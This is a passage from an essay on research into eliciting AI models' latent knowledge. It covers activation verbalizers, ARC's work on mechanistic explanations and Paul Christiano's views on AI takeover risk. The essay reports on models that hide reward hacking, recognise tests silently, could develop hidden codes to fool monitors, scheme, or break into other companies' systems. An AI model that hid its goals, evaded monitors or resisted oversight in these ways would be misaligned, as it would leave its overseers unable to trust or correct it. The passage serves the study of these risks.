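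Self-report fine-tuning changes the parameters the model uses for its normal work, so it could make the model worse at that work. *Split Personality Training* puts an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays switched off while the main model writes its answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, which also means it cannot make the main model more honest. Developers have to switch the adapter on and question the persona to get its report.

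A hidden objective is also easier to reveal than the knowledge that worried ARC, because people can understand a bad objective as soon as a model states it. In the hardest SmartVault cases, the facts behind the theft involve concepts that people do not have, so the reporter has to translate them into a plain answer about the diamond.

### Translating internal activity into text

Other researchers try to read a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. In *LatentQA*, a second language model, the decoder, learns to answer open-ended questions about these activations. Its training requires examples with known answers, which researchers can create by, for example, instructing the first model to bring up quantum mechanics and then asking the decoder what that model is about to discuss. Like ARC's simplest strategy, this method trains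 only on facts that people already know.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They made two copies of the model that they wanted to study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training lowers the average error

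L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The text is the only link between the copies, so it has to carry information about the activation.

This closely resembles the contest proposals in which a reporter helps a second AI guess the predictor's internal state, and ARC's counterexample applies to it too. The tendency ARC identified did appear in some early runs, where the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers fixed this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced reconstruction accuracy much, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning. This fairly simple precaution has been enough so far, but the researchers still think that enough further training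 would probably produce hidden codes.

The explanations account for only 60–80% of the variation in the activations, and the verbalizer can leave out a small but important fact with little effect on that figure. It also invents details. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur at several nearby words are more likely to be true. But these checks compare the explanation with the text the model was reading, and there is nothing similar to check claims about the model's own reasoning against.

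One experiment gives indirect support to such claims. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the explanations of its activations. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted the edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often after this change, so the text had captured something that affected its choice.

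The same method suggests that models often recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, but the measured suspicion generally fell when the researchers made tests more realistic. It also rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it.

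The experiment closest to ELK used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in its reward. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the verbalizer and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

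The researchers had trained the verbalizer only on general text, which contained nothing about the fictional study. But it began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had the relevant knowledge in its parameters. This supports Christiano's idea that an answerer sharing a model's parameters can report what the model knows. The success rate was still low, and the result depended on where in the network the activations came from. A verbalizer that read activations from just before the network's midpoint sometimes named the Oxford study, while one that read them from two-thirds of the way through revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

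Anthropic has used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses less on fully explaining how networks work and more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

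Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Besides inventing details, the verbalizer that Anthropic described in May 2026 needed too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training. It wrote hundreds of tokens (pieces of words) for every activation it read, so checking every token of a long transcript was also impractical.

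## From trained answers to explanations: ARC's work from 2022 to 2026

ARC ended 2022 without a way to train an honest reporter. Its counterexamples worked because training compared answers, and a human simulator gave the same answers as an honest reporter wherever people could check. ARC therefore turned from training answers to explaining how a network produces its outputs. An explanation, in ARC's sense, is a mathematical object that one algorithm finds and another uses. It may be as large and unreadable as the network, because no person has to understand it.

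ARC had two uses in mind for explanations. One was mechanistic anomaly detection, which starts from cases that people trust. In the SmartVault, developers would collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond is certainly there, and find an explanation of why the camera shows it. On each new input, an algorithm would check whether that explanation still accounts for the picture. If a thief has rigged the camera, the picture looks the same but has a different cause, so the algorithm raises an alarm. The overseer in the 2021 post could then detect, without having to ask anyone, when a good result had come about in a bad way, but it still couldn't determine what the loss should be.

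Low probability estimation predicts how often a model will do something too rare to appear in tests, such as causing a catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. The 2021 argument handles the RSA-2048 case badly. Low probability estimation could help there because the model's parameters already determine what it would do, even if it has no plan yet.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of the second use. Suppose a catastrophe detector goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model, but measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results takes only about three million. This shortcut depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, and that knowledge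 has to come from the structure of the network.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimate, derived from the network's internal workings, can always be at least as accurate for the same computing time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen outputs resemble observed ones. A deceptive model exploits that assumption by behaving well in every test.

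In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the ARC researcher Michael Winer illustrates the rule with number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first 2³⁰ numbers, which is a little over a billion:

S = (1/2³⁰) Σ λ(i)

Suppose we compute λ for 1,000 random numbers and the values sum to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, on the assumption that the other billion values look like these. The mechanistic estimator starts from two heuristic assumptions, that the values average zero and that they are independent. The unchecked values then contribute nothing, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumptions hold, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, and a sum of 40 in 1,000 values could easily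 arise by chance. Mathematicians can prove the first assumption. Winer notes that nobody had proved the second, but that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

The same rule can give absurd results. Suppose a function of n bits returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling estimates its average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator that starts from zero gives 100/2ⁿ. The estimator can give 1 only if it also receives an explanation of why the function always returns 1. ARC believes that every such pattern has a short explanation, a belief it calls the no-coincidence principle.

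Written out, the conjecture concerns an estimator G that receives a network's parameters θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. In about the time it takes to run the network M on 1/ε² inputs, G must achieve

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with the same number of runs. The explanation π can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. Under these conditions alone, π could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network an additional random input and requires G to be accurate on average across that input's values, so that a single explanation has to work for many questions.

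An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a stronger version of the principle adds that an algorithm can build π alongside training, for about the cost of training itself. *Competing with sampling* calls a doubling of that cost "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". This standard is looser than Christiano's in 2021, when he wanted safe methods to cost little more than unsafe ones.

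### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC first tried low probability estimation on small language models. Jacob Hilton, who now leads its research, said in the talk *Low probability estimation* that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling on these models. Methods that searched for inputs producing the rare output did even better. ARC then moved to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically.

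The main result is a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights without running any inputs through it. A multilayer perceptron is a plain network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each resulting number. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues presented the method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), with Christiano as one of the senior authors. Their algorithm keeps an approximate description of how the activations in each layer are distributed, using averages, covariances and, if needed, higher-order quantities called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates how each layer changes this description until it reaches the output.

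For networks n units wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² if ε is small enough and the function in each layer is a polynomial. They also tested networks 256 units wide with the function used in many real models. With two hidden layers, their best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

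The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695.

But a random network has learned nothing, so there is nothing hidden in it to find. The guarantees do not extend to trained networks. When the researchers used their estimates to train a tiny network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary gradient descent. Christiano wrote in the comments on his 2026 post that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He would count success on AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained models, as a huge milestone.

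### Why ARC wants to watch training

It may be impossible to explain a neural network by studying it only after training. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the new code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a computation this well, no feasible analysis of the finished network would reveal it. ARC's answer is to follow the whole of training and record each new structure as gradient descent adds it.

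Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator would receive it too. Winer writes that this could produce an "epistemically competitive" overseer, the term from the 2021 post. ARC still wants this property, but now hopes to get it from a record of training instead of a network that has learned to answer questions.

This part of the plan is far from ready. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator. Mechanistic anomaly detection is even less developed. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and he writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can explain it either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models get a low loss at all.

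### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi. Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its plan. He put the full plan's chance of success at about zero and thought his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

His greatest worry was how to decide which facts need explaining. A language model that reads "Barack" continues with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nobody can derive those events from its weights. ARC has to accept some patterns like this as given. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as a pattern in the data, it can't use the explanation to detect a model that behaves well only for show.

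Christiano replied after returning to ARC in 2026. He agreed that the earlier plan was worrying, because ARC had been prepared to accept even some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, without explanation. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than it could by playing games. Only facts about the input data may go unexplained, and ARC will prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". A search for simple facts would not settle on "This model always behaves well", because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

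Matolcsi also asked how the search for explanations would allocate its resources. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but have no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would look better, so the search might use up its resources working out the theory of gravity before it reached anything about deception. Christiano answered that ARC no longer builds explanations around selected questions. It wants one explanation with roughly as many parameters as the network, and the estimator can spend extra computing time on details that have no structure to explain. He conceded that ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. He proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since gradient descent trains the model by lowering that loss.

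These replies make the plan clearer and more ambitious, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact. Christiano thinks this is good, since ARC will succeed or fail faster. Matolcsi thanked him but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

Another objection resembled Alfour's point about thinking that happens outside the network. An AI guarding the diamond might build a second AI or hire people, and an explanation based only on these helpers pursuing their goals could leave out their tampering with the cameras. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align the systems it builds. ARC would offer such an AI the same good alignment methods it would offer human researchers, but could not promise anything about later systems.

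ARC often responded to such difficulties by saying that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. After fifteen months there, Matolcsi still could not say what this meant. In 2021, a reader had made much the same complaint about epistemic competitiveness. Christiano's proposal about predicting the loss gives this idea a more definite meaning, at least for facts about the world.

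Matolcsi's doubts about anomaly detection and low probability estimation remain open. If a guardian AI defeats a robber's swarm of nanobots with its own swarm, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so anomaly detection might raise the same alarm as it would for a hacked camera. Low probability estimation has trouble with the RSA-2048 case because any realistic set of inputs gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate would be too small to affect training. ARC acknowledged this and expected to need a more sophisticated version of the method.

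### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano spent part of the intervening years in government, working on AI safety and standards. By 25 August 2026 he had published *Returning to ARC*, in which he announced that he was ARC's executive director again and planned to spend the next six months mainly on its research agenda. He describes that agenda as a backup in case more ordinary alignment methods fail.

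Christiano thinks developers may end up with models that seek reward or that scheme, behaving well to gain power later. Developers can penalise bad behaviour that they catch, but this may only teach a model to avoid getting caught. A model scheming to be widely deployed would also do whatever made it look aligned in tests. He concludes that "there is no way to structure behavioral training to penalize these behaviors". As in ARC's counterexamples, this is because behavioural loss cannot distinguish between two models that act alike in training.

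This is compatible with the 2021 post, in which the overseer's role was to correct the behavioural loss. Christiano has kept the idea of a better-informed loss and still requires the method to be general. He has dropped the trained question-answerer, so the algorithm now looks quite different, as he guessed it would.

The purpose of the loss has also changed. In the gradient hacking example, the overseer's loss was meant to keep training moving towards a better model, not to punish the attempt. Now Christiano wants the loss to penalise a model whose way of thinking would lead to bad behaviour in new situations. He does not return to the earlier problem of judging which parameters lie on the way to a better model. When a commenter asked why a model would not learn to game the explanation instead, he said that ARC would test any proposed algorithm against an adversarial model trying to get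 a low loss. ARC does not yet have a method that meets this standard.

ARC's estimator would predict outcomes without reporting motives. Christiano told another commenter that, in games where a chess program was not trying to win, the estimator would give it a lower chance of winning but would never report that it was not trying. To catch an attempted takeover, people could ask the estimator how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. This resembles his 2021 suggestion that people without microscopes ask what their descendants will discover. An AI might still take over in a way that no investigation would reveal, and he called even a more searching version of the question "far from bulletproof".

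### His odds and a commenter's doubts

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. To achieve those goals, ARC would have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about their behaviour that sampling cannot. He is confident that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He expects the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

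The May 2021 post contained no comparable forecasts. In *My research methodology*, Christiano had given a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of failure, but ARC's present goals are different and have a deadline, so the difference between the two figures does not mean he has become less confident. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that this will become clear within 6–12 months. He made a similar prediction in 2021, expecting to know by the end of 2022 whether to wind down the theory work. The present plan has more precise tests, such as whether ARC can explain the AlgZoo models.

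One commenter thought the 20–30% figure was far too low and said that no current alignment technique has a chance of scaling further. They argued that most alignment work consists of adding reinforcement learning tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. They also said that recent hacking incidents had occurred at about the same rate across companies that invested very different amounts in alignment, and that supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models breaking into other companies' systems.

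Christiano replied that, by his definition, a method breaks down when developers can no longer use it to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. Existing systems had not reached that point, and he thought developers could push existing methods, including simple monitors and adjustments to training tasks, much harder. He also thought it fairly likely that AI would take over because developers had badly applied methods that could have worked. The incidents are good evidence that developers applied the methods badly, but weaker evidence about how well the methods could work. The commenter allowed that success was possible, and Christiano did not try to settle their remaining disagreement about how likely it was.

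### Later statements

The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. His website lists him as ARC's executive director and as a technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

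In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment". ARC's blog had no newer research overview by late September, when Winer's was still the first post listed.

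By 16 November his estimate for the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel (2026) reported in the interview *Paul Christiano* that he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping it under control. Patel summarised the remaining hope as AI systems solving alignment while their own abilities grow rapidly. In 2021 Christiano had hoped that improvised methods would last long enough for AI to take over the alignment work. In *Returning to ARC* he warned against relying on this, because research by AI may be optimised to look good in the short term and people may have too little time to check it.
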